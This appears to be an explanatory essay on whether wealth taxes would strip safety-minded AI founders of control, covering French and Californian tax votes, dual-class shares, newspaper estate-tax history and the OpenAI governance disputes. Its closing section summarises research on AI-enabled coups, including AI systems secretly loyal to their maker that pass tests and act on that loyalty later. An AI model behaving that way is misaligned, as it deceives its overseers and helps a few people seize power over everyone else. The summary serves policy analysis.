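# Founder control of mission-driven AI labs as an objection to wealth taxation

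## Wealth taxes, voting shares and safety-focused AI companies

A wealth tax is a tax on the value of what a person owns minus debts, whether or not the owner has sold anything. Founders of AI companies hold most of their wealth as shares in those companies, so a founder without enough cash to pay the tax may have to sell shares and lose the votes that come with them. Some of these companies are mission-driven labs, which a charter or governing body binds to a stated public purpose besides profit, usually the safe development of AI. Critics of wealth taxation argue that whoever ends up with control of such a lab would care less about that purpose than its founders do.

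### Why a billionaire can be short of cash

Most tax systems tax shareholders when their shares pay a dividend, which counts as income, and when they sell shares at a profit, which counts as a capital gain. They don't tax increases in the shares' value before a sale. California follows this pattern. According to *Proposition 42* (2026), a briefing from the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, California taxes the income people make from stocks and investment accounts but doesn't tax them for owning these assets. It does tax a few other possessions, including cars, on their value each year.

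Founders of large companies can go decades without owing tax on enormous gains in their shares. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, together own about 12% of its parent company, Alphabet. *The Government Has a Bigger Slice of Google Than Its Founders Do* (McLean, 2026) values that stake at about $547 billion. The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose figures McLean cites, found that the two men's shares gained $133 billion in value between 2020 and 2023. Brin and Page did not sell, so they owed no tax on the gain. McLean, who is sceptical of wealth taxes, answers that the share price already reflects the corporate taxes that investors expect the company to pay. Alphabet paid $26.7 billion in tax in 2025, and the market values the company at 35 years of profit. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of about $935 billion for governments' claim on Alphabet, well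 above the founders' stake. This argument concerns whether the tax is fair, and a founder who owes it would still have to find the money.

Founders can find it hard to raise the cash for a wealth tax. Young companies seldom pay dividends, because they spend what they earn and attract investors through growth. A founder's salary is small compared with a large stake. Private shares don't trade on an open market, so a founder who wants to sell must find a buyer and often needs the company's consent. If a founder owns 10% of a company that investors value at €20 billion, the stake is worth €2 billion on paper, and an annual tax of 2% on it is €40 million. A founder with no other assets can borrow against the shares or sell some of them.

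### Shares, votes and company purpose

An ordinary share carries economic rights and voting rights. The economic rights are a claim on the company's value, through dividends or the proceeds of a sale. The voting rights are a say in shareholder decisions, above all the election of directors. Anyone who sells a tenth of their ordinary shares gives up a tenth of both. But a company's charter can separate the two, and many technology founders have arranged for their companies' charters to do so.

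Founder control is the power of founders to decide shareholder votes or choose directors, whatever share of the company they own. Founders usually get this power through dual-class shares. They keep a class of shares with more votes per share, and outside investors buy a class with fewer votes or none. A share with more than one vote, often ten, is called a super-voting share. If founders own 12% of a company in ten-vote shares and everyone else owns the remaining 88% in one-vote shares, there are 208 votes for every 100 shares. The founders cast 120 of them, or 58%, which is enough to win any ordinary shareholder vote. A super-voting share usually becomes an ordinary share when its holder sells it, so the buyer of a ten-vote share gets one vote and the other nine disappear.

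Some companies separate voting power from economic ownership more completely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a share that carries votes but no claim on the company's value. Its co-founders hold that share through a company they own.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns with a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI both have this form. The law gives directors wide discretion over how to strike the balance, and in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, only shareholders above a minimum stake can sue to enforce it. So it still matters a good deal who chooses the directors.

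### The objection and the reply

The control objection is the argument that a wealth tax would force founders of safety-focused AI labs to sell shares and so lose control to worse owners, such as rival companies, states, or investors who want quick profits. On this view, the public would gain some revenue, but the people most willing to put safety ahead of growth would no longer control the labs.

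The main reply is that a few founders' control over such a powerful technology is itself a dangerous concentration of power, however good their intentions. If a tax loosened that control, that would be a reason to support the tax.

### France: a 2% floor and the case of Mistral

Both arguments were fairly abstract until legislators began to vote on taxes that would have fallen on AI founders. The first such votes came in France, on a proposal from Zucman, who teaches at the Paris School of Economics and at Berkeley. Under his proposal, people with fortunes of €100 million or more whose total taxes came to less than 2% of their wealth each year would pay the difference. In an interview, The Connexion's *Gabriel Zucman on France's 'Zucman tax'*, he estimated that about 1,800 people would pay and that the state would collect about €20 billion.

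The National Assembly passed a version proposed by Green members in February 2025, because the far right abstained. The Senate, where the right has a majority, rejected it. The proposal came back that autumn as amendments to the 2026 budget, and this time the Assembly rejected it.

Mistral, a Paris company that develops AI models, had become the test case by then. Investors valued it at €11.7 billion, but it was not yet making money. Il Foglio's *Mistral AI is growing in France* (2026) reports that opponents such as the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion saw it as the prime example of the damage the tax could do to innovation. According to the article, Arthur Mensch, one of the founders, would have had to sell part of his stake, perhaps to buyers outside the European Union, or hand shares to the state, which Il Foglio calls expropriation. The article adds that under the tax Mistral might not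 have doubled its value, which passed €21 billion in September 2026, but this is conjecture because the tax never took effect. Aghion and Il Foglio worried about innovation and European ownership of an AI company, and safety hardly came up in the French debate.

Zucman thought the problem rare. He told The Connexion that the very rich earn around 6% a year on their wealth, so the great majority could pay 2% in cash. The few who could not might spread the payment over several years or pay in company shares. He was more worried about exemptions. Some left-wing members of the Assembly had suggested a lighter version that would start at €10 million but exclude shares in family firms or in "innovative" sectors, which would presumably have spared Mistral's founders. France's earlier wealth tax, the ISF, had exempted large stakes in companies, and Zucman said that shortly before its abolition French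 billionaires paid an effective rate of 0.005%. Because very rich people tend to own companies, an exemption that protects founders can eliminate most of the tax's revenue.

### California: Propositions 40 and 42

California's vote mattered more for the leading labs, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco. In October 2025, Saez, the economist Robert Reich and SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, a union of 120,000 health care workers, announced the ballot initiative that became Proposition 40 (Dhenin, 2026, *Taxing the Wealthy in California Got Harder*). It would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of anyone worth more than $1 billion who lived in the state at the beginning of 2026. The tax covered stakes in companies, and one clause used a founder's voting power to estimate the size of the stake. The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion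 from roughly 200 people, most of it for health care.

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed the measure early and tried to keep it off the ballot. In June 2026 the union offered to cut the rate to 2%, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Newsom's office replied that the tax was still fundamentally flawed, and the talks collapsed. Technology billionaires paid for two rival measures, Propositions 41 and 42, either of which could have cancelled Proposition 40 even if voters approved it. Both qualified for the ballot on June 24, according to Ballotpedia's *Two California tax initiatives targeting personal asset taxes and special tax rules*.

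On November 3, 2026, voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2%. Opponents had spent $378 million, more than ten times what supporters spent, according to Hwang (2026) in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*. Brin alone gave $100 million. The result is weak evidence of how voters judged the control objection, because the campaign centred on other arguments. Opponents warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax payments, and Newsom and his allies argued that a one-time tax could not fix the state's finances.

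Proposition 41 failed and Proposition 42 narrowly passed. The Associated Press reported on November 13 that Proposition 42 was set to pass, with a lead of 2.6 percentage points and an estimated 96% of votes counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). The measure amends the state constitution to forbid new state taxes on the ownership of personal property, including business interests, intellectual property and financial assets. It does not affect real estate or existing income taxes. The operative text, which GrowSF's *Annotated Legal Text* reproduces, covers taxes on the "ownership or control" of such assets. On a plain reading, the state could not get around the ban by taxing a founder's control of shares instead of their value.

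The amendment also restricts retroactive taxes. The California Secretary of State's *Proposition 42*, the entry in the official voter guide, describes a ban on new taxes based on a taxpayer's conduct or status before the tax takes effect. Proposition 40 had relied on such a rule. It determined who would owe the tax by where they lived on a date ten months before the vote, so that nobody could avoid it by moving away during the campaign.

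The amendment also rules out gentler wealth taxes. Many Democratic leaders had said they wanted the wealthy to pay more but disliked how Proposition 40 was written. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) point out in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that these leaders can no longer consider a different tax on assets. The amendment would even block a state wealth tax designed to leave founders' votes untouched. The legislature cannot override the ban, so lifting it would require voters to pass another ballot measure.

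The union's president, Dave Regan, said on election night that it would try again in 2028 if the legislature "fails to deliver a real solution" for health care funding. A new wealth tax would now have to accompany or follow a repeal of Proposition 42. Wesley Hussey, a political scientist at California State University, Sacramento, told the Associated Press that 2026 had been the time to pass such a measure and that an equally favourable electorate was unlikely in the near future.

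### Proposals still live in late 2026

Proposition 42 binds California but not Congress, where Democrats made large gains in the same election. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna have proposed a federal wealth tax, the Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has reintroduced her own, which would also tax much smaller fortunes. In France, both chambers again rejected the 2% floor during the debates on the 2027 budget. The Assembly voted it down on October 16 (Boursorama, *Budget : l'Assemblée rejette la taxe Zucman sur les "ultrariches"*, 2026) and the Senate did so in November (Jacquot, *Budget 2027 : le Sénat écarte à nouveau la taxe Zucman*, 2026). The Socialists and the left-wing party La France insoumise have nevertheless made the tax a central issue for the 2027 presidential election.

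| Proposal | Rate | Threshold | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Khanna, United States | 5% every year | $1 billion | Faces a likely veto and a Senate filibuster |
| Warren, United States | 2% every year, 3% above $1 billion (2021 version) | $50 million (2021 version) | Same obstacles |
| Zucman floor, France | At least 2% every year, counting other taxes | €100 million | Both chambers voted no; an issue for the 2027 election |

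Neither American bill is likely to become law soon. President Trump can veto any tax increase, Democrats lack the Senate votes to defeat a filibuster, and some moderate Democrats are wary (Rainey, 2026, *Democrats Eye New Wealth Taxes, Even as California Ballot Initiative Falters*). Andrew Lautz and Garrett Watson of the Tax Foundation, whom Rainey quotes, expect the 2027 proposals mainly to prompt discussion that will shape later policy. An EU-wide wealth tax is even further off, because all 27 member states would have to agree. European countries can act alone, and Norway, Spain and Switzerland already levy annual wealth taxes.

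Several other plans to tax the rich, which news reports often group with wealth taxes, tax income rather than wealth. Senator Chris Van Hollen's bill would add a surtax on incomes above $1 million, starting at 5% and rising to 12% above $5 million. Voters in Washington State upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million. A founder who draws a modest salary and sells no shares would owe little or nothing under either, so the control objection barely applies to them. The objection is strongest against the taxes in the table, which are due every year, because a founder who sells shares to pay one year's tax has to sell again the next year. Proposition 40 would have taxed founders only once.

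## The case that a wealth tax would take safety-focused labs from their founders

Founders who oppose wealth taxes usually complain that they would lose their companies. The control objection holds only if they are right and the next owners would be worse for everyone else. The full argument has six premises, all of which must be true.

1. Nearly all of a founder's wealth is shares in the company. If the founder also has large savings or other investments, they can pay from those and keep every share.
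2. The founder can pay the tax only by selling shares. If a bank will lend the money, or the tax authority will wait for it, no sale has to happen.
3. The votes leave with the shares. If the founder's power rests on a separate voting share, they can sell ordinary shares and still control the company.
4. The buyers are profit-seeking funds, rival companies or foreign states. If the shares go to employees, a foundation or thousands of small investors, control may not pass to anyone in particular.
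5. Those buyers would weaken safety. If they would run the lab much as the founders do, the founders have lost something and the public has not.
6. The harm outweighs what the tax achieves. If it doesn't, the loss of control is a real cost of the tax but one worth paying.

Public opponents of wealth taxes have concentrated on forced share sales and lost voting power. They have said less about who would buy the shares, and almost nothing about safety.

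### Forced sales

Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the defence technology company Anduril, warned in December 2025 that California's proposed wealth tax would force founders to sell big pieces of their companies. He also feared owing tax on wealth that no longer existed. After a market crash, a nationalisation or a wartime ban on selling shares, he wrote, "I am screwed for life" (Ma, 2025, *California tech founders unload on a proposed state wealth tax*). He thought the state could then seize his home and garnish his wages.

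Dylan Field, co-founder of the design software company Figma, pointed to a second cost. Founders could not pay the tax in company stock, and if they sold stock to raise cash, they might owe capital gains tax. If that tax took a third of the proceeds, a founder would have to sell $150 million of shares to pay a $100 million wealth tax. Field added that after a bad year a founder might have to accept a lower valuation for the company, take a loan that would be hard to repay, or leave California.

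Mike Solana centred his case on control in *Relax, It's Just the End of Private Property Nov 4* (2026), published in Pirate Wires, the technology newsletter he runs. He wrote that the measure would "permanently end the concept of founder-controlled startups" in California. Founders who stayed would "be forced to sell control of their companies", and many could go bankrupt. After speaking to 15 technology billionaires, he reported that those who planned to leave saw no other way to guarantee control. Much of his alarm came from the clause that used voting power to estimate the size of a founder's stake.

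Garry Tan, the chief executive of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, took up Solana's article. He wrote in *California's Tech Industry Kill Switch* that founders would have to go bankrupt or surrender control. Another post on his site, Garry's List, attributes this to founders' shortage of cash. Fortune (2026) reported that the investor Mark Cuban made the same point in August 2026.

These men were defending founder-run companies in general, so their arguments apply to Figma as well as to an AI lab. The harms they named were lost startups, lost jobs and the seizure of private property. They may still be right about the forced sales, though their case is stronger for founders of young private companies than for everyone else. *As billionaires debate California's wealth tax, a tech investor suggests other ways* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Friedberg, a technology investor who also opposed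 the tax, complained on a podcast that many very rich people borrow against their assets and live off the loans. People who can borrow to live can usually borrow to pay a tax bill, at least once. An annual tax is harder to pay with loans, because the debt grows every year unless the founder has income to repay it.

Representative Ro Khanna, the measure's best-known defender in Congress, had accepted part of the complaint by January 2026, conceding that the measure's language needed work and that he didn't want it to reach illiquid stakes or voting shares. In August he suggested that founders who were short of cash could hand shares to the state in exchange for a loan to pay the tax. He also argued that such founders were only some of the people the tax would hit. Anthropic's co-founders are moving out of this cash-short group because their company listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Its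 shares now have a daily price, and holders who are free to sell can easily find buyers.

### The buyers

The economist Philippe Aghion debated Gabriel Zucman at a gathering of French startups in September 2025. According to French Tech Journal's *Wealth Tax Smackdown*, Aghion said France must not "force founders to sell their companies to foreign buyers" or it would miss the AI revolution. He also asked whether it was fair to treat a volatile valuation as cash in the bank. He was open to some taxes on large fortunes, and suggested a 0.5% rate with exemptions for younger firms, or a levy on idle wealth in family holding companies. Zucman answered that cases like Mistral were "a few dozen exceptions" that did not justify giving up the reform.

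Aghion was concerned about French and European ownership, but Mistral has kept selling shares abroad with no wealth tax in force. Samsung, a South Korean company, led its €3 billion funding round in September 2026, and an American fund, PSG Equity, took part alongside a European Commission fund, Il Foglio reports. The founders' percentage of the company falls both in a funding round and when they sell shares to pay a tax. But money from a funding round goes to Mistral, which can spend it on chips and data centres, while money from a sale to pay the tax goes to the state. Aghion's argument is therefore stronger as a warning about capital than about foreign ownership.

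Rivals want shares in safety-focused labs. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that when Anthropic went public, Google, which develops the competing Gemini models, invested about $10 billion, and the chip supplier Broadcom bought about $1 billion of stock. Both bought from the company rather than from founders who needed cash. A rival can also own a large stake without getting votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, describes a Class N share that has no general voting rights and belongs mainly to strategic business partners. These shares generally become ordinary voting shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. An objector therefore has to show who would gain votes as well as who would gain shares.

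Foreign states are the least likely of the feared buyers, because American and French law let the government block many foreign purchases of sensitive technology companies. A small stake bought on a stock exchange could escape review but would not bring control.

### The founders as stewards

The idea that particular founders make an AI lab safer comes from the labs. Anthropic's prospectus commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It also explains that the seven co-founders will keep their power through a special voting share, the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of general shareholder votes. Anthropic justified this by calling the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, quotes that phrase and concludes that Anthropic had insulated itself from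 investor pressure so that it could pursue what it thinks best for humanity.

Anthropic used the phrase to explain its voting structure to investors, not to argue about taxation, and it was praising the people who run the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows AI safety, found that the company was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Because a prospectus is a sales document, this may be weak evidence of how the founders would act in a crisis. It is still some reason to doubt the objection, even though the objection takes its best phrase from the same filing.

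Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. If the trustees do their job, the lab's caution does not depend on the founders alone. Mowshowitz still expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

### The argument from safety

No prominent critic of wealth taxes appears to have argued that such a tax would make AI more dangerous by taking labs from careful founders. That objection has to be put together from ideas in several sources. The idea of a forced sale comes from Luckey, Solana and Tan, the idea of an unwelcome buyer comes from Aghion, and the idea of the founder as steward comes from Anthropic.

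The argument is strongest when applied to the kind of decision an AI lab makes. Suppose a company finds that its new model can help people build a biological weapon. It can release the model, delay it for months of further work, or abandon it. A company makes few such decisions and may be unable to reverse them, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in the company. Investors would profit from an early release and could lose no more than their investment if it went badly, so they have a financial reason to accept more risk than the public would. A founder who would delay despite that incentive is valuable to everyone else, so on this view even a small chance of losing that founder matters.

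A rough calculation shows how small the chance could be. Let *p* be the probability that the tax moves control to new owners, *d* the amount by which those owners raise the probability of a catastrophe, *L* the loss in a catastrophe and *B* the benefit of the tax. The objection succeeds if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *B*.

The union behind Proposition 40 expected it to raise $100 billion. If every dollar raised counts as a dollar of benefit, *B* is $100 billion. If *L* is $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, the two sides are equal when *p* × *d* is one in a thousand. A 10% chance of moving control and a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of catastrophe would reach that level. Somebody who thinks a catastrophe could kill most of humanity would set *L* far higher, so an even smaller *p* × *d* would be enough.

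Nobody has measured *d*, and it could be negative. If new owners would be more careful than the founders, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or answer to more people, the same multiplication gives an argument for the tax. A very large *L* magnifies the guess about *d* whether *d* is positive or negative, so the high stakes don't support the objection without evidence about how different owners behave.

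The argument also rules out more than its supporters may want. If even a small chance of losing a careful owner is intolerable, founders should not sell shares to buy houses, and labs should not issue new shares to pay for computers. Founders also leave eventually, with or without a wealth tax. Anthropic has planned for this. Once most of the co-founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. A wealth tax could at most make the change of control happen sooner. That would still matter a lot if the most dangerous decisions fall within the next few years, as many people at the labs expect, but much less if they are decades away.

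### Losing the majority and losing influence

Solana and Tan claim that founders would lose control outright. That depends on whether a forced sale ends their voting majority. Founders whose share of the votes falls from 58% to 52% can still elect the directors and win every other ordinary shareholder vote. If their share falls from 51% to 49%, they can be outvoted.

The weaker claim that founders would lose influence is easier to defend. If a group of founders holds 52% of the votes, they lose their majority when a member with 3% sides against them. A founder who never had a majority needs more allies after each sale, and has less to bargain with when investors ask for a board seat in return for new money. This claim covers founders whom the strict claim leaves out, such as one with a tenth of the votes and considerable personal authority.

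But the weaker claim, that a founder would lose influence rather than control, also implies less harm. It makes *p* larger in the calculation above but *d* smaller, because a founder who has to compromise more often can still argue for delay. An objector who falls back on this claim should also stop saying that the tax would hand the lab to rivals.

### Family newspapers and the estate tax

The best precedent comes from American newspapers. In the 1960s and 1970s, families that had owned local papers for generations and regarded them as a public trust sold many of them to chains. Many publishers blamed the federal estate tax, which falls on the property a person leaves at death. Their trade association, the Newspaper Association of America, was still making this case decades later, when its president, Sturm, called the tax one of the biggest contributors to the demise of independent papers.

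In 1953, 95 chains owned 485 newspapers, according to Neiva's *Chain Building* (1996). That was a little over a quarter of the country's dailies. By the early 1980s chains controlled about two-thirds of them, according to Helle's *The Impact of Estate Taxes on Independent Daily Newspapers* (1984). Between 1976 and 1982 owners sold 354 papers, 313 of them to groups.

The estate tax could force heirs to sell a newspaper. The top rate was 70% until 1982, and the tax authority valued a paper at what a buyer would pay for it. Chains paid up to 60 times annual earnings. A lawyer for the independent papers gave a Senate subcommittee the example of a paper that earned $250,000 a year. A chain might pay $12.5 million for it, so the heirs would owe over $8.5 million. If they borrowed that sum, the interest would be more than three times the paper's earnings. George Frazier, who owned the *Shelbyville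 Daily Union* in Illinois with his sister, told Helle that if either of them died "we would have to sell".

Congress considered a remedy for newspapers. Representative Morris Udall of Arizona took up the cause after a chain bought his home-town paper in Tucson, according to Time's *Newswatch*. His Independent Local Newspaper Act would have let a paper pay into a trust during the owner's lifetime to cover the future estate tax. The company could deduct the payments, the trust's earnings would be tax-free, and the trust would not count toward the owner's estate. A later version would have recovered some of the tax if an heir sold the paper within 15 years.

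Publishers were divided. *Favored tax status for family-owned newspapers?* (Littlewood, 1979) reported that they wondered what readers would think of newspapers that enjoyed a special tax break. Only six of the Illinois owners or representatives whom Helle interviewed favoured relief for newspapers alone. The Treasury also had doubts. Its witness at the 1981 hearings, published as the Senate Finance Committee's *Additional Estate and Gift Tax Issues* (1982), testified that a similar concession for farmland had done nothing to stop the concentration of farm ownership, as Helle notes. Congress never passed Udall's bill. It cut the estate tax for everyone in 1981 and created a $1.3 million exemption for family businesses and farms in 1997, according to the National Newspaper Association's briefing *Estate Taxes*.

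Tax law also encouraged chains to buy newspapers, according to a 1982 study by the economists James Dertouzos and Kenneth Thorpe of the RAND Corporation, which Helle summarises. They calculated that a chain saved an average of almost $4 million in tax by acquiring a newspaper, plus about 25 cents for every dollar it paid. A chain could also accumulate profits without penalty if it meant to spend them on acquisitions, while an independent newspaper risked a penalty if it saved profits for its owner's estate tax. The chains' tax breaks let them offer higher prices, which raised the estate tax on families who did not want to sell.

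Lower production costs don't seem to explain the high bids. *Economic effects of media concentration* (Dertouzos and Trautman 1990) studied 129 newspaper firms and found that chains were no more efficient producers than independents. In earlier testimony to Congress, Dertouzos (1980) attributed the spread of media conglomerates to the appeal of growth and of spreading risk, and gave tax benefits only as a possible third cause.

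Neiva gives the estate tax a smaller role in her history. She attributes consolidation to the combined effects of new technology, labour relations and regulation, and to ambitious executives who exploited them. Some sales fit her account. William Fay, whose family had owned the *Jacksonville Journal-Courier* since before the Civil War, sold it because a modern press would have cost up to $2 million. He told Helle that estate taxes "really didn't play a part".

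The press critic Ben Bagdikian called inheritance taxes a primary reason families sold or listed their papers. But he thought the chains grew chiefly because investors had discovered how profitable newspapers were, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Chain buyouts of family papers*. *History of Ownership Consolidation*, by the newspaper brokers Dirks, Van Essen, explains that many publishers went public largely to raise money for acquisitions.

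Family disputes also led to sales. The Binghams of Louisville sold their papers to Gannett in 1986 after a brother and sister failed to agree on a price for her shares. *Farewell To More Family Dynasties* (Morton, 1995) lists scattered heirs and money trouble among the usual causes of such sales, along with the estate tax. Morton counted about 460 newspaper companies that had changed hands in the previous ten years, after Congress had lowered the top estate tax rate.

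The estate tax probably hastened many sales, especially where one elderly owner held most of the shares, but nobody has shown that it caused most of them. Helle himself suspected that for every sale the tax decided, there might be another in which the owners could no longer afford the business or had no willing heir. The comparison with a wealth tax is also loose. The estate tax took up to 70% at once, just after the owner had died, when control had to pass to somebody. Proposition 40 would have taken 5% from founders who were still running their companies, although an annual tax could add up to a great deal over a generation.

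The papers' later record also doesn't clearly show whether the new owners were worse. Littlewood describes how the Panax chain ordered its papers to run two scurrilous articles about President Carter on the front page and fired two editors who refused. But he thought the *Belleville News-Democrat* had become much better under a chain, because it was competing with a rival for readers.

The New York Times Company and the Washington Post Company sold shares to the public in 1968 and 1971, respectively, and their owning families kept control through a separate class of stock. A family with such a structure could sell ordinary shares to pay the estate tax and still choose most of the directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, named the *Times* as one of the models for Anthropic's published plan for five classes of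 shares.

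## The case that founder control is itself a dangerous concentration of power

The special shares that kept newspaper chains from taking over the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* also kept other shareholders from removing the owning families, however badly they ran their papers. A badly run newspaper does limited harm, but critics of founder control argue that nobody should be impossible to remove from control of a company whose AI may one day outperform people at most work.

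### Owners nobody can dismiss

At most large companies, shareholders can replace the directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. A founder with a majority of the votes chooses the directors, so nobody can remove the founder without the founder's consent. Everyone else has to rely on the founder's good intentions, which can change. The founder will also eventually retire or die, and may leave the votes to somebody the public knows even less about.

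OpenAI's founders argued about the danger of founder control in 2017. OpenAI was then a two-year-old nonprofit that hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work. Its founders had decided they needed a for-profit company to raise billions of dollars for computing power. Elon Musk, a co-founder and the main funder, wanted to be its chief executive and own more than half of it, according to emails and messages that OpenAI (2024) published while Musk was suing it.

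Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members. On a board of 16, he expected to have 25% of the influence. He added that if everyone else the founders had invited onto the board was truly against them, "we should probably lose".

A week later two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk in an email that they had been careless about what such control would mean for the world. The plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want to control the finished AGI, but he had insisted on control throughout the negotiation, and they feared he would keep it "despite current intent to the contrary". They thought it was a bad idea to create a company in which he could become a dictator if he chose. Musk had also argued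 that the others' greatest power was their freedom to leave. They disagreed, because a company on track to AGI would matter far more than any individual in it. Musk broke off the talks nine minutes after they sent the email.

Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, returned to the subject when he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that he said the founders did not think one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". Altman said that the other founders once asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and that Musk replied it might pass to his children. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman also told the jury that Musk had promised to keep control only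 in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so.

Altman was defending himself against Musk when he gave this evidence, and OpenAI chose which emails to publish. But Sutskever and Brockman wrote their emails years before the lawsuit, and they also questioned Altman, asking why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motivation. Their worry about Musk applies to anyone who can keep control after changing their mind about giving it up, whatever their character.

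Defenders of founder control can reply that founders often check one another. In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman called Altman "a genuine counterbalance" to Musk. At Anthropic, seven co-founders share the special voting share, so one who wanted to do something reckless would have to contend with the other six. This is a safeguard against one person's whims, but a much weaker one against a mistake the whole group makes. People who founded a company and grew rich together are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of a financial return within a few years had stopped them from objecting to Musk's terms sooner.

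Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to check all of the company's founders at once. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the choice of its five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thought could help preserve Anthropic's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

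OpenAI's history shows that directors with a clear legal right to remove a founder may be unable to make the removal last. In November 2023 its nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later testified that the reasons included his honesty and "his resistance of board oversight". Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him left. Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, testified that he then backed his reinstatement to keep the company from being destroyed. The episode doesn't show how a board would fare in a dispute over a dangerous model. According to an independent review, the directors dismissed Altman because they and he no longer trusted each other, and worries about safety were not the reason.

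### Control without much at stake

Lawyers and economists worried about founder control long before AI companies existed, mostly on behalf of other shareholders. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) examines people who control a company while owning less than 15% of it. Normally, a manager with few shares can lose the job if the company does badly, while an owner with most of the shares can't lose control but bears most of the loss from a bad decision. Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that someone with a small stake and a majority of the votes faces neither pressure.

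Suppose a founder controls a company and owns 25% of it. The founder can make a decision that brings them a private benefit of $100 million but reduces the company's value, such as having the company overpay for another business they own. The founder bears 25% of the company's loss, so they come out ahead as long as the company loses less than $400 million. If the founder had sold most of their shares and kept 5% of the company and full control, they would bear only 5% of the loss and come out ahead as long as the company lost less than $2 billion.

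In general, if the founder owns a fraction *a* of the company and would gain a private benefit *b*, a decision that costs the company *c* pays for the founder whenever

*a* × *c* < *b*, or equivalently *c* < *b* / *a*.

Because the stake is in the denominator, the problem grows faster as the stake gets smaller. Bebchuk and Kastiel give the following figures, with the private benefit still at $100 million.

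| Founder's stake | The decision pays for the founder if the company loses less than |
|---|---|
| 30% | $333 million |
| 25% | $400 million |
| 10% | $1 billion |
| 5% | $2 billion |

A fall in a founder's stake from 30% to 25% adds about $67 million of room for bad decisions, while a fall from 10% to 5% adds $1 billion.

The evidence Bebchuk and Kastiel collect mostly supports this reasoning. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick studied American dual-class companies between 1995 and 2002 and found that companies were worth more when insiders owned more of them and less when insiders had more votes. Using the same sample, Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found that as the gap between votes and ownership widened, chief executives earned more and more often made acquisitions that destroyed value. These are correlations, and founders who insist on extra votes may differ from other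 founders in ways that also affect performance. Some scholars, including Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, argue that secure control is valuable because it lets a talented founder carry out a plan that investors don't yet understand. Bebchuk and Kastiel answer that even a very able founder will make more bad choices as the founder's stake shrinks, until the harm outweighs the benefit of the founder's talent.

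Their argument is less straightforward for a mission-driven lab. The private benefits they describe include more than money, so a founder may also favour a strategy because it would "move the world in a direction that the controller favors". Delaying a dangerous model fits that description. Suppose a founder would personally give up $100 million to avoid the risk of releasing it. With a 25% stake, the founder would accept a delay that cost the company up to $400 million, and with a 5% stake, up to $2 billion. Shareholders might call such a delay wasteful, but the public, which would have borne the risk, could be grateful for it.

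The arithmetic shows that a controlling founder with a small stake is freer to ignore profit, but not what the founder will do with that freedom. The control objection assumes that founders will use it for safety. They could equally use it to beat a rival to AGI or to build a model that spreads their own politics, and the other shareholders could not stop them. Giving founders larger stakes would not solve this, because even a founder who owned every share would bear only a small part of the harm from a dangerous model.

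### Seizing power with AI

AI companies also raise a danger that car makers and newspapers don't. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Seizing a country by force has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and if enough of them refuse, the coup fails. AI that could do their jobs would make their refusal matter much less.

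Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. The head of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to their maker, which would behave normally in tests and act on that loyalty once an army or a government depended on them. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design to gain power before anyone else had a comparable system.

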